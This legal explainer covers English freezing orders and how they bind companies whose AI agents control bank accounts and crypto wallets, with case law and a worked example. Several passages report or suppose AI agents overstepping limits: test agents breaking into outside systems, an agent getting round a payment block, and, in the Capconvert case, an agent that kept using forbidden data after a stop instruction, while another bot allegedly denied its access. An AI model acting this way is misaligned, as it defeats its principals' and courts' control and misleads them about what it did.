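# Freezing orders and AI agents that hold or move assets

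## What a freezing order is and what an AI agent with payment powers is

A freezing order is a court injunction that forbids a person from disposing of or dealing with their assets up to a stated value. Lawyers also call it a freezing injunction or, after one of the first cases, a Mareva injunction. Courts mostly grant one while a claim for money is pending, so that there are assets left to pay the claimant if they win. The applicant is the party who obtains the order, and the respondent is the person or company whose assets it freezes. The maximum sum is the stated value, usually the claim plus interest and costs. A respondent who disobeys is in contempt of court, and an English judge can order prison, a fine or the seizure of assets. A bank or any other third party that knows of the order and helps to breach it risks the same penalties.

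A lawsuit can take years to reach judgment, and until then a defendant can ordinarily use their property as they please. A defendant who expects to lose can empty their accounts, leaving the winner with a judgment worth very little. Courts issue freezing orders to prevent this.

The law on freezing orders developed around people who give payment instructions and banks that carry them out. An AI agent here means an AI system that chooses and carries out payments and transfers without a person approving each one. Such an agent can now give the payment instructions, and when it holds the keys to a cryptoasset wallet, it can also do much of what a bank does to carry them out.

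### Origin and growth

English judges long refused to help a creditor before judgment. Under a Victorian decision, *Lister & Co v Stubbs*, a court could not make a defendant give security for a debt that the creditor had yet to prove. Foxton (2024), in *The Big Freeze*, a talk he gave as a judge of London's Commercial Court, dates the change to 20 May 1975, when a barrister asked Donaldson J to stop a respondent from taking funds out of London banks. Donaldson J refused, but two days later the Court of Appeal granted the injunction in *Nippon Yusen Kaisha v. Karageorgis and Another* (1975). The claim was for the hire of a ship, and nobody could find the charterers, though they had money in a London bank.

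The same court gave fuller reasons on 23 June in *Mareva Compania Naviera SA v International Bulkcarriers SA* (1975). The owners of the ship *Mareva* had let it to charterers at $3,850 a day, payable half-monthly in advance. The charterers sub-let it to carry fertiliser to India, and the Indian High Commission paid £174,000 of freight into their London account. The charterers used that money to pay the owners two instalments, but missed the third, due on 12 June, and sent telexes saying that they had to stop trading. By the time of the hearing the ship was past Cape Town, and the owners might have to finish the voyage unpaid while the charterers spent the freight money.

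Lord Denning relied on a 1925 statute that let a court grant an injunction wherever that appeared "just or convenient". He reasoned that a creditor whose debt was due had a right, which the court could protect even before judgment if the debtor might otherwise get rid of his assets. Roskill LJ agreed on the narrower ground that the owners arguably had a lien over the freight, and recalled that the Commercial Court had consistently refused such applications. The charterers had no lawyer at the hearing, and two of the three judges said they would reserve their views until they had heard the other side, so the decision was rather weak authority for the new remedy.

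Freezing orders still spread quickly. In 1979 one judge counted about 20 applications a month, almost all successful, and in 1986 another complained of hundreds a year. The early orders covered only assets in England, but by the start of the 1990s judges were also freezing assets abroad. One judge had called the worldwide freezing order rare. According to Foxton, it is now the default application in the Commercial Court.

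For decades an applicant also needed a claim that the English court could try, unless a statute provided otherwise. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for several overseas territories and Commonwealth states, rejected that requirement in *Broad Idea v Convoy Collateral* (2021). The applicant wanted an order in the British Virgin Islands to support a lawsuit in Hong Kong. Lord Leggatt, for the majority, explained that a freezing order protects the right, usually a future one, to enforce a money judgment. That right can need protection whether the judgment comes from the local court or from a foreign court whose judgments the local court will enforce. English courts have since adopted this reasoning.

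### What an applicant must show

The list in 2TG's *A Practical Guide to Freezing Orders*, a handbook by a London set of barristers, has four conditions:

- There is a serious issue to be tried.
- The respondent owns or controls assets against which the applicant could enforce a judgment.
- There is a real risk of dissipation, so that without the order a judgment would go unpaid.
- The order is just and convenient in all the circumstances.

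Dissipation means moving, hiding or spending assets without proper reason. According to 2TG, an applicant for a worldwide order must also show that the respondent's assets in England are too small to meet the claim and that there are grounds for believing the respondent has others abroad.

The first condition used to be called a "good arguable case", and many documents still use the phrase. It caused trouble because the same phrase refers to a stricter test in disputes over whether an English court has jurisdiction, where the judge asks which side has the better of the argument. In *Isabel dos Santos v Unitel S.A* (2024), which concerned a freezing order that an Angolan telecoms company had obtained against its founder, the Court of Appeal held that the stricter test does not apply to freezing orders. Popplewell LJ, with whom the other two judges agreed, added that the test is the ordinary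 one for interim injunctions, a serious issue to be tried, and that the old phrase had never meant anything different in substance.

He saw no logic in using the merits test to limit a harsh remedy. If a claim is good enough to go to trial, the judgment it may produce can deserve as much protection as the judgment on a stronger claim. He thought the judge should take the harshness into account when considering the other conditions, the exceptions in the order and the applicant's promise to pay for any damage. Foxton is less sure that a freezing order should be as easy to get as an ordinary interim injunction. When a claim fails at trial, an ordinary injunction usually turns out to have been a mistake, but the judge may still have been right to grant a freezing order on what was known at the time, and the respondent may then get no compensation.

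Popplewell LJ returned to the subject in a Brick Court Chambers lecture, *The Mareva at 50* (2025). In his experience, the choice between the two phrases would rarely have changed the outcome, and the merits test would have to be much stricter to restrain anyone. Canada's federal court and most of its provinces require a strong prima facie case, and New York requires a claim that is more likely than not to succeed. Australia, New Zealand and Singapore set a threshold close to the English one. Popplewell LJ also observed that English judges seldom consider the fourth condition separately once they have found the others. If he is right, the outcome usually depends on the risk of dissipation. He also reported that, in a show of hands at an anniversary seminar in June 2025, the judges and lawyers present tended to think that courts grant these orders too readily.

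### A hearing with one side absent

Applicants nearly always apply to the judge without telling the respondent, because a warning might prompt the transfers they fear. A court can still freeze assets when the respondent has had notice, as it did with Ms dos Santos, who had about 14 months' notice.

Because the judge hears only one side, the applicant owes the court a duty of full and frank disclosure. The applicant must disclose everything material, including the defences the respondent is likely to raise, any delay in applying and any harm the order may do to innocent third parties. Awkward documents must be drawn to the judge's attention, not just included in a thick bundle of exhibits. If the applicant breaches the duty, the court will presumptively set the order aside, although it may keep it in place and penalise the applicant in costs. Foxton, speaking as a judge, says the duty has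 a weakness because applicants now present such long lists of points against themselves that a judge with little time can miss the one that matters. He compares these lists to the side effects recited in American drug advertisements.

The judge's order then follows a template, the Ministry of Justice's *Model Order for a Freezing Injunction* (2025). Stevens & Bolton's *The freezing injunction at 50* (2025) explains that the template came into use in April 2025 and replaced an older form in a practice direction that the same reforms revoked. Applicants must start from the model and point out and justify every departure from it.

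The first page carries a penal notice, a warning in capital letters to the respondent and to anyone else who knows of the order. The central prohibition comes in two versions, one for assets in England and Wales and one for assets worldwide. The worldwide version forbids the respondent to take assets out of the country, or to sell, give away, run down or otherwise deal with an asset anywhere in the world, unless the remaining assets are still worth more than the maximum sum. The respondent may still spend a fixed weekly amount on living expenses, pay for legal advice and deal with assets in the ordinary and proper course of business. The model also contains a disclosure order, which requires the respondent to list their assets and say where they are, and paragraphs for third parties. One of these, the Babanaft proviso, limits how far a worldwide order affects people outside the court's territory.

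The last pages set out the applicant's undertakings, which are promises to the court. The most important is the undertaking in damages, a promise to pay any compensation the court orders if it later finds that the order caused the respondent a loss. A second undertaking covers losses to anyone else. The applicant also agrees to pay the reasonable costs that the order causes third parties, including the cost of finding out whether they hold any of the respondent's assets. This matters to banks, and would matter just as much to a software company that had to search its systems for a respondent's wallet. The applicant also undertakes not to enforce the order abroad, or use information obtained under it in other proceedings, without the court's permission.

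If an unjustified order pushes a company into receivership, the applicant may owe up to the full value the company had just before. A judge can therefore require a bank guarantee to support the undertaking, but will not refuse an applicant merely for being unable to provide one. In a 2024 case he decided, Foxton said that an applicant who cannot properly back the undertaking is in a weak position to object if the court asks for a list of the applicant's own assets.

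The first order lasts only until a second hearing, the return date, which the judge usually sets 7 or 14 days later. At that hearing the respondent can argue for the first time that the order should end or that its terms are too wide, and 2TG warn applicants that this hearing is the hardest part of the process. If the judge continues the order, it normally stays in force until trial. Anyone who has received the order may apply to change or end it at any time, even before the return date, after first informing the applicant's lawyers. The respondent can also end it by paying a sum specified in the order into court as security.

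### An order against a person

A freezing order is a command to the respondent. It does not attach to the assets, so the applicant gets no security over the bank account or house it mentions. The respondent's other creditors are still entitled to payment, and the court will ordinarily vary the order to let the respondent pay a genuine debt that has fallen due. If the respondent is insolvent, the applicant has no priority over the other creditors. An applicant who wins at trial must still enforce the judgment by other means. The nearest French equivalent, the *saisie conservatoire*, does attach to the asset and secures the claim.

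A proprietary injunction also stops someone from moving assets, but here the applicant claims to own the money or coins already, for example because a thief took them. The court is protecting those particular assets, so it is more reluctant to let the respondent spend them on lawyers or living expenses, as they may belong to someone else. Victims of fraud often ask for both kinds of order at once, and the 2025 reforms introduced a second model order for that situation. Governments can also impose a state sanctions freeze on people they have listed under sanctions legislation, without any private claim for money. This typically bars all dealings with those people's funds unless the government grants a licence.

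Because a freezing order works by commanding people, it is most effective when the respondent needs someone reputable to move the money. Popplewell LJ said in his lecture that Mareva injunctions are effective mainly through banks, solicitors and similar intermediaries, who would have to know about a forbidden transfer and take part in it.

### What an AI agent can do with money in 2026

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, defines an autonomous financial agent as software built on one or more large language models that holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions on its own without needing human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as banks' payment networks, exchanges and other agents. The definition excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules and assistants that wait for a person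 to press "confirm". The agents it covers range from those that work within a spending policy, with people reviewing their transactions from time to time, to those for which people set only a goal and some limits.

The most ordinary way for such an agent to pay is through a bank. Banks let business customers' accounting and payroll programs send payment instructions through software interfaces, and a company can give an agent the credentials to use one. The agent then decides whom to pay and when, but the bank makes the payment and can refuse to do so.

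Agent payment protocols, which are newer, are sets of rules that let one program request money and another pay it. Under x402, which the exchange company Coinbase started, an agent asks a web server for something that costs money, such as a data feed. The server replies with the long-standing web status code 402, "Payment Required", and machine-readable payment instructions. The agent pays and repeats its request. The Machine Payments Protocol, which the payments company Stripe wrote with the blockchain project Tempo, extends the idea to running accounts, where the agent locks up funds at the start and then signs a stream of small vouchers against them as it uses a service. The Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, sits on top of existing payment systems, both conventional and blockchain-based, and lets agents agree on the terms of a payment before they commit to it.

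Mao and colleagues judged the Machine Payments Protocol the most mature of the group in early 2026 because it was running on a live network, while x402 had early adopters but no formal standard. They could cite only small amounts. The proposers of one Ethereum standard for trade between agents reported a little over $3 million of transactions on a single platform, and nobody had audited the figure.

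An agent can also hold a wallet itself. Whoever has the signing key to a cryptoasset wallet can send what is in it. Systems such as OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, let a language model control such a key directly or sign with delegated authority. A wallet is self-custodied when the user or the user's agent holds the key and no intermediary can block a transfer. Freezing orders fit this case worst because there is no bank to stop the assets from moving.

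English law treats human beings and bodies such as companies as legal persons. An AI agent is neither, so it cannot own the money it moves, and nobody can sue, fine or imprison it. Legal duties fall on the people and companies around it. These include the principal, which is the person or company for whom the agent acts, and the principal's directors and staff if it is a company. They also include the banks that hold the principal's accounts and the provider, which is the company that supplies or hosts the agent, its model or its wallet software. To hold one of them answerable for something the agent did or knew, a court may have to treat the agent's act or knowledge as theirs, which lawyers call attribution.

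### Company R

Suppose that an applicant has obtained a worldwide freezing order against Company R with a maximum sum of £1,000,000. Company R has given an AI agent control of its money, which is in three places:

| Where the asset is | Value | Who besides the agent can stop a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| London bank account | £700,000 | A bank within the English court's reach |
| Singapore bank account | £200,000 | A bank in another country |
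| Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a self-custodied wallet | £300,000 | No intermediary |

The total is £1,200,000. The London account alone holds less than the maximum sum, the sort of shortfall that justifies a worldwide order. Under the model wording, Company R must leave the London money where it is, apart from spending allowed by the exceptions. It may use its assets outside England only while its total assets remain worth more than £1,000,000, so it has a margin of just under £200,000. The agent still has working credentials for both accounts and the key to the wallet, and it will go on paying as before unless someone changes its instructions or access.

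## Which assets are frozen when software holds or controls them

Paragraphs 6 to 10 of the Ministry of Justice model order largely determine whether Company R's agent may make a particular payment. Paragraph 6 contains the prohibition and the maximum sum, paragraphs 7 and 8 define the assets, and paragraphs 9 and 10 contain the exceptions.

### The prohibition and the definition of assets

The verbs in paragraph 6, "dispose of, deal with or diminish the value of", cover most of what an agent can do with money, including making a bank transfer, swapping one token for another and pledging coins as security for a loan.

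Under the worldwide version, how much the respondent may still use depends on where the assets are. If the English assets are worth more than the maximum sum, the respondent may use them as long as those left in England stay above that sum. If only the worldwide total exceeds the sum, the respondent must leave everything in England alone and may use foreign assets only up to the excess.

Paragraph 7 covers assets held in someone else's name or owned jointly. An optional phrase in square brackets adds assets in which the respondent is interested "legally, beneficially or otherwise". In a footnote, the Ministry of Justice tells applicants not to ask for this phrase as a matter of course and to justify it in each case. The next sentence, which is standard, is a control test that adds any asset the respondent can use or dispose of as an owner could, directly or through someone else. A further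 optional sentence treats the respondent as having that power if a third party holds or controls the asset in accordance with the respondent's instructions. Applicants should include only the parts of the model that they realistically need. Two orders based on the model can therefore cover different assets, so whoever configures an agent has to work from the order itself.

Paragraph 8 lists particular assets, with a house, a business and money in bank accounts as sample entries. None mentions cryptoassets, but paragraph 6 applies to assets of every kind, and an applicant who knows a wallet's address can add it to the list. Software can match a listed address exactly, but would have to work out from other facts whether an unlisted wallet belonged to the respondent. The Ministry of Justice also warns that an order mentioning uncleared cheques might oblige the respondent to try to stop them.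 A similar question arises for payments that an agent scheduled before the order but can still cancel.

### How strictly judges read the words

The leading decision on the control test concerned Mukhtar Ablyazov, the former chairman of a Kazakh bank, which accused him of misappropriating more than $10 billion. In 2009 the bank obtained an order freezing his assets up to about £451 million. Around that time and over the next year, he signed four loan agreements, each for £10 million, with two companies in the British Virgin Islands. He directed payments from the loans, including more than $16 million to his former solicitors and about $390,000 to lawyers for other defendants. The bank suspected that he controlled the lenders, but the courts assumed for their decision that the loans were genuine.

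Lord Clarke, speaking for a unanimous Supreme Court in *JSC BTA Bank v Ablyazov* (2015), held that judges may devise new orders to meet new methods of evasion but must read an existing order strictly. People who breach a freezing order can go to prison, so they need to know what it forbids. Under the older, narrower wording, Ablyazov's right to borrow was not one of his assets, though lawyers would ordinarily call it one. Courts and textbooks had long accepted that a freezing order does not stop a respondent from borrowing money and spending it.

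The bank won on the control test. Each agreement let Ablyazov use the loan at his sole discretion and direct the lender to pay anyone he chose. He could therefore deal with the lender's money as if it were his own, so the order allowed him to spend it only within its exceptions. The lender's right to cancel the undrawn part of the loan made no difference until the lender used it. Lord Clarke also read the sentence about third parties as widening the control test.

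If the lender has to pay whomever Company R names, an agent that draws on the company's credit line to pay a supplier would be doing much the same as Ablyazov did. If the lender may approve or refuse each payment, the company has a better argument that it does not yet control the money.

### An agent's wallet, a trust and a company

The ether in the agent's wallet is the simplest case. An AI agent cannot own anything, so the ether belongs to Company R. The order therefore covers it, even though the blockchain shows only an address and no employee has ever seen the key, which the agent generated.

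Suppose the agent also looks after coins that Company R holds on trust for its customers. Company R is the legal owner, but the benefit belongs to the customers. In 2000, in *Federal Bank of the Middle East v Hadkinson*, judges held that an order over a respondent's "assets" did not reach money he held for other people, because that money would not be available to pay the claimant. In 2010, in *JSC BTA Bank v Solodchenko*, the Court of Appeal held that newer wording, "legally, beneficially or otherwise", did reach trust assets. Lord Clarke agreed that the control test alone does not reach them. Whether the order freezes the customers' coins will therefore depend on whether the applicant persuaded the judge to include that optional phrase.

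If the agent sets up a company and puts assets into it, the company owns those assets, even if one person holds all the shares. WLR Daily's *Lakatamia Shipping Co Ltd v Su and others* (2014) summarises the basic rule that the assets of a respondent's wholly owned company are not the respondent's assets, but the shares are, so the respondent must not make the company dispose of property in a way likely to reduce the shares' value.

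After *Ablyazov*, claimants argued that a sole shareholder and director controls the company's assets. A deputy judge rejected that argument in *FM Capital Partners v Marino* (2018). According to Clyde & Co's *FM Capital V Marino & Ors* (2018), he reasoned that a director who moves the company's money acts as its organ or agent, not in their own right. Serle Court's *Freezing Orders* (2018), a conference paper from a barristers' chambers, welcomes this as a return to orthodox company law and notes that nobody made submissions to Lord Clarke about such companies in *Ablyazov*. There is an exception for non-trading companies that serve as the respondent's "pockets or wallets". Browne and Schurr (2019), in *English High Court Confirms the Scope of Freezing Injunctions*, say it covers a company that has no active business and whose assets the respondent deals with outside the ordinary course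 of business.

A subsidiary that Company R formed years ago, with staff and customers, could therefore go on making ordinary payments. If the agent registers a new company after the order and sends it the ether, the transfer is a dealing with Company R's asset, and the new company is likely to fall within the exception. The reasoning in *FM Capital* also depends on a director making decisions for the company. If Company R's agent signs transfers from a subsidiary's wallet and the subsidiary's director decides nothing, the applicant can argue that Company R controls the coins directly.

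### Orders against whoever holds the asset

A court can sometimes grant a freezing order against someone the applicant has no claim against, if that person holds assets that could go towards a judgment against the main defendant. Lawyers call this the Chabra jurisdiction, after *TSB Private Bank International v Chabra*, decided in the early 1990s. David Quest (2026), sitting as a deputy High Court judge, restated the test in *Benjamin Gilbert & Anor v Broadoak Private Finance Limited*. There must be good reason to suppose that some process, ultimately enforceable by the courts, would make the assets available to satisfy such a judgment. The power is exceptional, and judges must take care not to use it oppressively against innocent people.

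A freezing order can bind a holder whose assets do not belong to the respondent. HSF Kramer's *High Court revisits jurisdictional scope of freezing injunctions* (2010) describes an order against companies whose assets the main defendant did not own but controlled in substance. Mondaq's *Case Alert*, a note on a 2018 decision, cites an earlier ruling that a court can also restrain the respondent's debtor from dissipating the debtor's own assets.

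In the case Quest decided, a property finance company owed about £4.2 million under a judgment, and large sums had gone from it to its director's estranged wife and to a Spanish company. The finance company had apparently paid for the wife's Lamborghini, Ferrari and villa in Dubai. An earlier judge had frozen all the assets of both recipients up to £3.9 million. Quest thought this fair for the wife, because much of the money had been spent and tracing the rest would hardly have been practical. He thought it much harder to justify for the Spanish company, which had received only €140,000 on the evidence then before the court. In the end he discharged the order because the court had no jurisdiction over the two recipients, who were outside England.

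A wallet provider could be a Chabra respondent only if it holds something. A company that supplies software for a self-custodied wallet has no key or coins, so a Chabra order against it would preserve nothing. A custodian that keeps the key and holds coins for Company R could be a respondent, but the applicant would seldom need a separate order against it. The order against Company R already covers the coins, and a custodian that knows of that order must not help to breach it. A separate order is more useful where the custodian claims the coins as its own or seems to be helping to hide them. Some providers hold one part of a divided key, so they can block a transfer but not make one. It is harder to argue that these providers hold the asset, though the applicant would still want to notify them of the order.

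### Cryptoassets, their location and pooled wallets

English judges accept that cryptoassets are property. Reed Smith's *English High Court grants freezing and disclosure orders* reports a recent example, in which a court helped the victim of a cryptocurrency theft. A 2025 Act confirmed that a digital thing can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a right that the holder can enforce by suing, the two traditional legal categories.

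The location of a cryptoasset is less clear. A blockchain has copies in many countries at once, and a key can exist in several places or in someone's memory. In early fraud cases judges treated coins as located where their owner was domiciled, and later decisions have looked at the owner's residence. These were mostly preliminary rulings, often made with one side absent. *Freezing Crypto Fetch.Ai v Persons Unknown*, a commentary on one such case from 2021, accepts for this reason that the case's value as a precedent is not high. The model order's limits depend on whether an asset is in England, so uncertainty about its location affects which payments an agent may make.

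Another difficulty arises when an exchange holds the coins. In *Jahangir Piroozzadeh v Persons Unknown Category A* (Trower, 2023), the claimant had lost 870,818 units of Tether, a coin whose value tracks the US dollar, in an investment scam. Investigators traced the coins to customer accounts at two exchanges, one of them Binance. Binance gave uncontradicted evidence that it credits the customer's account and then sweeps the coins into a central "hot wallet", where it treats them as its own general assets. Hundreds of transactions an hour passed through each hot wallet. By the time the claimant obtained an injunction, the customers' accounts had long been almost empty. Trower J thought tracing the coins any further was close to impossible and discharged the injunction against Binance. Mondaq's *Hong Kong court discharges proprietary injunction against Binance hot wallet* reports that a Hong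 Kong judge later approved his decision.

English law allows tracing through some pools. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown*, another Tether case, the High Court held that a claimant can trace through a mixed fund for claims in equity, the branch of law that deals with trusts, but not at common law.

*Piroozzadeh* concerned a proprietary injunction, for which the claimant needs to identify particular coins, but an applicant for an ordinary freezing order does not need to do this. If Company R had ether at Binance, the order would apply to its account, regardless of what had happened to the coins it deposited. On Binance's description, Company R would have a right to draw on its balance, much as it has at a bank. In *Ruscoe v Cryptopia* (2020), however, a New Zealand court decided that another exchange held its customers' coins on trust for them, which would give Company R a share of the pool.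 Either way, Company R's asset would be worth roughly the same while the exchange is solvent. Pooling therefore does much more harm to a fraud victim who claims particular coins than to an ordinary creditor.

Some orders contain both kinds of relief. In *Frederik Ali Florian Detlev Sachs v Haydn Ross Snape & Ors*, a 2025 High Court dispute over cryptoassets, the judge used the new model order partly because it distinguishes clearly between them. An agent subject to such an order would need to keep a list of the coins the applicant claims to own, because those coins stay frozen even if the respondent's assets exceed the maximum sum.

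### The sum for Company R

Treat the ether for now as held abroad, so that Company R has £700,000 in England and £500,000 outside it, against a maximum sum of £1,000,000. The free amount is the worldwide total minus the maximum sum. The agent can take it only from the foreign assets, because nothing may leave the London account unless an exception applies. The total must continue to exceed £1,000,000, so the agent has to stop slightly short of the last figure in each row:

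| Value of the ether | English assets | Foreign assets | Total | Free foreign assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £300,000 | £700,000 | £500,000 | £1,200,000 | £200,000 |
| £150,000 | £700,000 | £350,000 | £1,050,000 | £50,000 |
| £100,000 | £700,000 | £300,000 | £1,000,000 | None |

If the ether halves in value, only £50,000 is free, and if it falls by two thirds, nothing is. The fall itself does not breach the order, because Company R has not disposed of anything, but a payment that would have been lawful before the fall may be a breach afterwards. For example, the agent might pay £100,000 from Singapore on Monday and plan to pay the same again on Tuesday. If the ether halves overnight, the total on Tuesday morning is £950,000, and the agent can no longer lawfully make the second payment.

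The agent must therefore recalculate before each payment, using current prices and exchange rates, because a limit calculated on the day the order arrived could soon be wrong. If Company R runs several copies of the agent, they need a shared record. Otherwise, two copies that each find the same £200,000 free and each spend £150,000 will together take the company £100,000 below the maximum sum.

The model order counts an asset at its market value minus any debt secured on it. If Company R had pledged the ether as security for a £100,000 loan, the ether would count for only £200,000. The company also could not safely add an undrawn credit line to the total, because the judge who first heard Ablyazov's case thought that treating a right to borrow as an asset would cause "intractable questions of valuation".

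A swap can breach the order even if it loses no money. If the agent sells all the ether for £300,000 of another coin, the total stays the same, but the agent has dealt with £300,000 of foreign assets when only £200,000 was free. Read literally, the order forbids this unless such trades are part of the company's ordinary business.

If a court decided that the ether was in England, Company R would have £1,000,000 there and £200,000 in Singapore. The free amount would be the same, but the agent would have to take all of it from Singapore. An agent that pays only from the Singapore account, within the free amount, therefore stays within the limits of paragraph 6 wherever the court decides the ether is, though it may also have to consider Singapore law.

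### The exceptions

Paragraph 9 makes exceptions for living expenses, legal costs and dealings in the ordinary and proper course of business. These exceptions cover the London account too, and they apply even when no free amount is left. Payments made under them still reduce the total, so if Company R pays £60,000 of wages from London, the free amount abroad drops from £200,000 to £140,000.

Software can apply the weekly limit on living expenses fairly well when it acts for an individual. It has to add up spending from every account, including cards it does not operate, and tell living expenses from other spending. Ablyazov's limit was £10,000 a week, so it could not have covered the roughly $500,000 that he directed towards a London property. Company R has no living expenses, so it cannot use this exception.

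The exception for legal costs is harder for an agent to apply. If the order gives a figure, the agent can compare the bills with it. If the order requires the respondent to tell the applicant's lawyers where the money will come from before spending it, the agent can hold the payment until someone has told them. But some orders allow "a reasonable sum" instead of a figure, and an agent is poorly placed to decide what fee is reasonable. The scope of the exception can be unclear even to lawyers. The model order has optional words that limit it to costs relating to "these proceedings", and Mishcon de Reya's *Babanaft, legal expenses and asset disclosure* argues that these words leave it highly questionable whether a respondent may pay for connected proceedings.

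The business exception matters most to Company R. An agent can compare a payment with the company's records, and a monthly payroll of the usual size to the usual people is easy to recognize as ordinary. Paying a supplier a year in advance or repaying a director's loan early is harder to judge, even if the company owes the money. The payment must also be proper, which depends on its purpose, and payment records may not show the purpose. The agent's own past transactions are an unreliable guide, because a month of nightly token trades does not necessarily make token trading part of the company's ordinary business.

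An agent cannot assume that every order contains these exceptions. In *Gilbert*, Quest found that the original order had left out living expenses by mistake, although the judge and counsel had discussed £2,500 a month. It also had no business exception, because the claimants' solicitor believed that orders made after judgment do not include one by default. Quest said that belief overstated the position.

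If it is unclear whether the order permits a payment, paragraph 10 allows the respondent and the applicant's lawyers to agree to higher spending limits or other changes without going back to court. The agreement must be in writing, so an agent should not act on an assurance given by telephone.

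## When an AI agent's transfer is the respondent's own breach

If Company R's agent makes a payment that the order forbids, sub-paragraphs (3) and (4) of the model order's paragraph 5 make it hard for the directors to excuse the payment by saying that the software made it and that nobody at the company chose it or knew of it. An individual respondent must not do a forbidden act personally "or in any other way", including through others acting on the respondent's behalf, on the respondent's instructions or with the respondent's encouragement. A company must not do it itself, by its directors, officers, partners, employees or agents, "or in any other way".

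In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, so the word "agents" in that list probably does not cover software. The applicant would rely on the closing words instead, but some orders lack them. Walden-Smith (2025), in *Hamza Lakhany v Danyaal Hasan*, discharged an order that had not followed the model. It forbade the respondent to deal with assets himself or by "instructing, causing or encouraging any other person, entity or third party". Software is not a person, and whether it is an entity is doubtful. Judges read freezing orders strictly, so an applicant with this wording would probably have to show that the respondent moved the money himself, using the software. Nobody argued that point in *Lakhany*, where the judge discharged the order because the applicant had not given full and frank disclosure.

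### The applicant's argument

The case against Company R has three premises and a conclusion:

- The order binds Company R.
- The AI agent makes the transfer under authority that Company R gave it.
- An act under the company's authority counts as the company's own act.
- The transfer is therefore Company R's breach.

Once Company R has notice of the order, it can hardly deny that the order binds it. Whether a message that only the software received gives the company notice is a separate question. The agent has no duties under the order because it is not a legal person. Giving the agent a copy may be a sensible way to change its behaviour, but the company remains just as answerable.

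The company may argue that it never authorised unlawful payments, even though it gave the agent bank credentials, a wallet key and a goal, such as keeping suppliers paid. But an employer could say the same about almost any misconduct by staff. It also doesn't help the company much that the agent chose a method nobody expected. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, discusses AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into outside computer systems during tests. He rejects the usual description of them as "rogue" because they were pursuing the goals they had, by whatever means they found. On that view, an agent that gets round a payment block to keep a supplier happy is still doing the company's work. The company's argument is stronger if it had told the agent to stop, and stronger still if a stranger gave the instruction to pay.

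Even if the agent had authority, the company is in breach only if a court accepts that the agent's act was the company's own. In the leading English case on companies, *Re Supply of Ready Mixed Concrete (No 2)* (1995), several concrete suppliers were under court orders not to operate unregistered restrictive agreements, but their local managers agreed with competitors to fix prices and share out work. Senior management had forbidden such agreements and did not know about this one, and the Court of Appeal accepted that as a defence.

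The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, disagreed and held the companies in contempt. The managers had made the agreement in the course of their employment, and a company can act only through people. If banning staff from making such agreements were a complete defence, a company could benefit from a forbidden agreement and say that its employees had disobeyed. The companies' efforts to comply were relevant only to the penalty.

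If a judge compares the agent to an employee, *Ready Mixed Concrete* suggests that Company R is in breach even if the agent disobeyed its instructions. If the judge treats the agent as a tool, the company made the transfer itself, as it would by setting up a standing order at a bank. The company's best answer is that neither comparison fits a malfunction. An employee who disobeys makes a decision that the law can attribute to the employer, whereas a software error may be nobody's decision. But the House of Lords reasoned that a company should not escape an order by telling its employees to comply, and that reasoning applies at least as well to software that the company chose and configured.

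The applicant must prove contempt beyond reasonable doubt, and proving knowledge is another difficulty. The Court of Appeal held in *Varma v Atkinson* (2020) that a person who knows of the order and knows what they are doing can be in contempt without realising that their conduct breaks it. The managers in *Ready Mixed Concrete* knew what they had agreed, but perhaps nobody knew about an AI agent's transfer until it was over. The applicant would reply that the directors knew the agent was running, that it held the key and that it paid people without asking. That reply is stronger the longer the directors leave the agent running after they hear of the order.

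An individual respondent may have more protection than a company. In *Hone v Page* (1980), a High Court judge held that an employer was responsible for acts his staff did in the course of their work if he had authorised them, or if he could reasonably have foreseen them and had not taken all reasonable steps to prevent them. If a judge applied this test to a sole trader with an AI agent, good precautions could prevent a finding of breach altogether.

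### *Capconvert v Brown*

A federal court in Northern California has dealt with an agent that kept working after a court order. Capconvert, a search marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown and his new company, Signyl. It alleged that he had secretly begun building Signyl while still working for Capconvert, and had used Capconvert's trade secrets to develop Signyl's machine learning models.

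Shortly after the lawsuit began, Capconvert obtained a temporary restraining order, a short-term American injunction. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), the order barred the defendants from using or sharing Capconvert's information. It also barred them from using, sharing or even interacting with any bot or AI agent whose development, training or prompts had drawn on that information.

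Capconvert then accused the defendants of continuing to use such agents. Its expert said the AI assistants behind Signyl's models still had access to Capconvert's information. Brown admitted that the agents had kept using the information after the order, but denied using it himself. He said he had told the agent to "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS" (scheduled jobs). The agent still continued to access and use the data, which Brown blamed on a "background process remaining alive". He called what was left "stop-work and residual self-audit artifacts".

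On 28 July 2026 a magistrate judge found that the defendants had violated the order, which expressly forbade Brown to use any bot developed, trained or prompted with Capconvert's data. Brown had used one anyway, so the judge said the distinction he drew between his own actions and the agent's "rings hollow". Brown also pleaded that he was "merely a lay person". The judge replied that nothing in the record suggested he had asked a technical expert whether his method of complying would work, and found it "self-evidently problematic" to offer a technical argument about compliance while admitting that he lacked technical expertise.

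Brown had some reason to doubt that a typed instruction would be enough. Tushnet's *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* describes an earlier preliminary injunction in the case, dated 26 May 2026. The evidence included an apparent prompt telling an AI agent that the rule against opening Capconvert files was "the most important rule you have" and that the agent had broken it on 26 February. Another bot allegedly denied that any such access had happened. A court may therefore have to choose between conflicting accounts from software. A respondent who has already seen an agent break a rule will also struggle to show that repeating the rule was a reasonable precaution.

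In the July ruling, the judge found a breach, but Faegre Drinker report neither a final finding of contempt nor a penalty. The judge also ordered the defendants to show cause (explain why the court should not hold them in contempt) for resisting a forensic examination of one of Brown's devices. American magistrate judges ordinarily certify the facts of a suspected contempt to a district judge, who makes the final decision.

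*Capconvert* is a limited guide to freezing orders. It was a trade secrets case, and the order named bots and banned their use. Brown was in breach because he kept using the agent, so the judge did not have to decide whether each file the agent opened was legally his act. A model freezing order does not mention software, so Company R may keep its agent running and is in breach only if there is a forbidden dealing with its assets. The standard of proof is also lower in America, where courts require clear and convincing evidence for civil contempt, while English courts apply the criminal standard.

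The ruling is more useful on what a respondent must do after giving a stop instruction. Like the concrete companies, Brown relied on having given an instruction to obey. The judge expected him to check that his method worked, with expert help if he needed it. An English judge could expect the same of Company R when deciding how much it was to blame.

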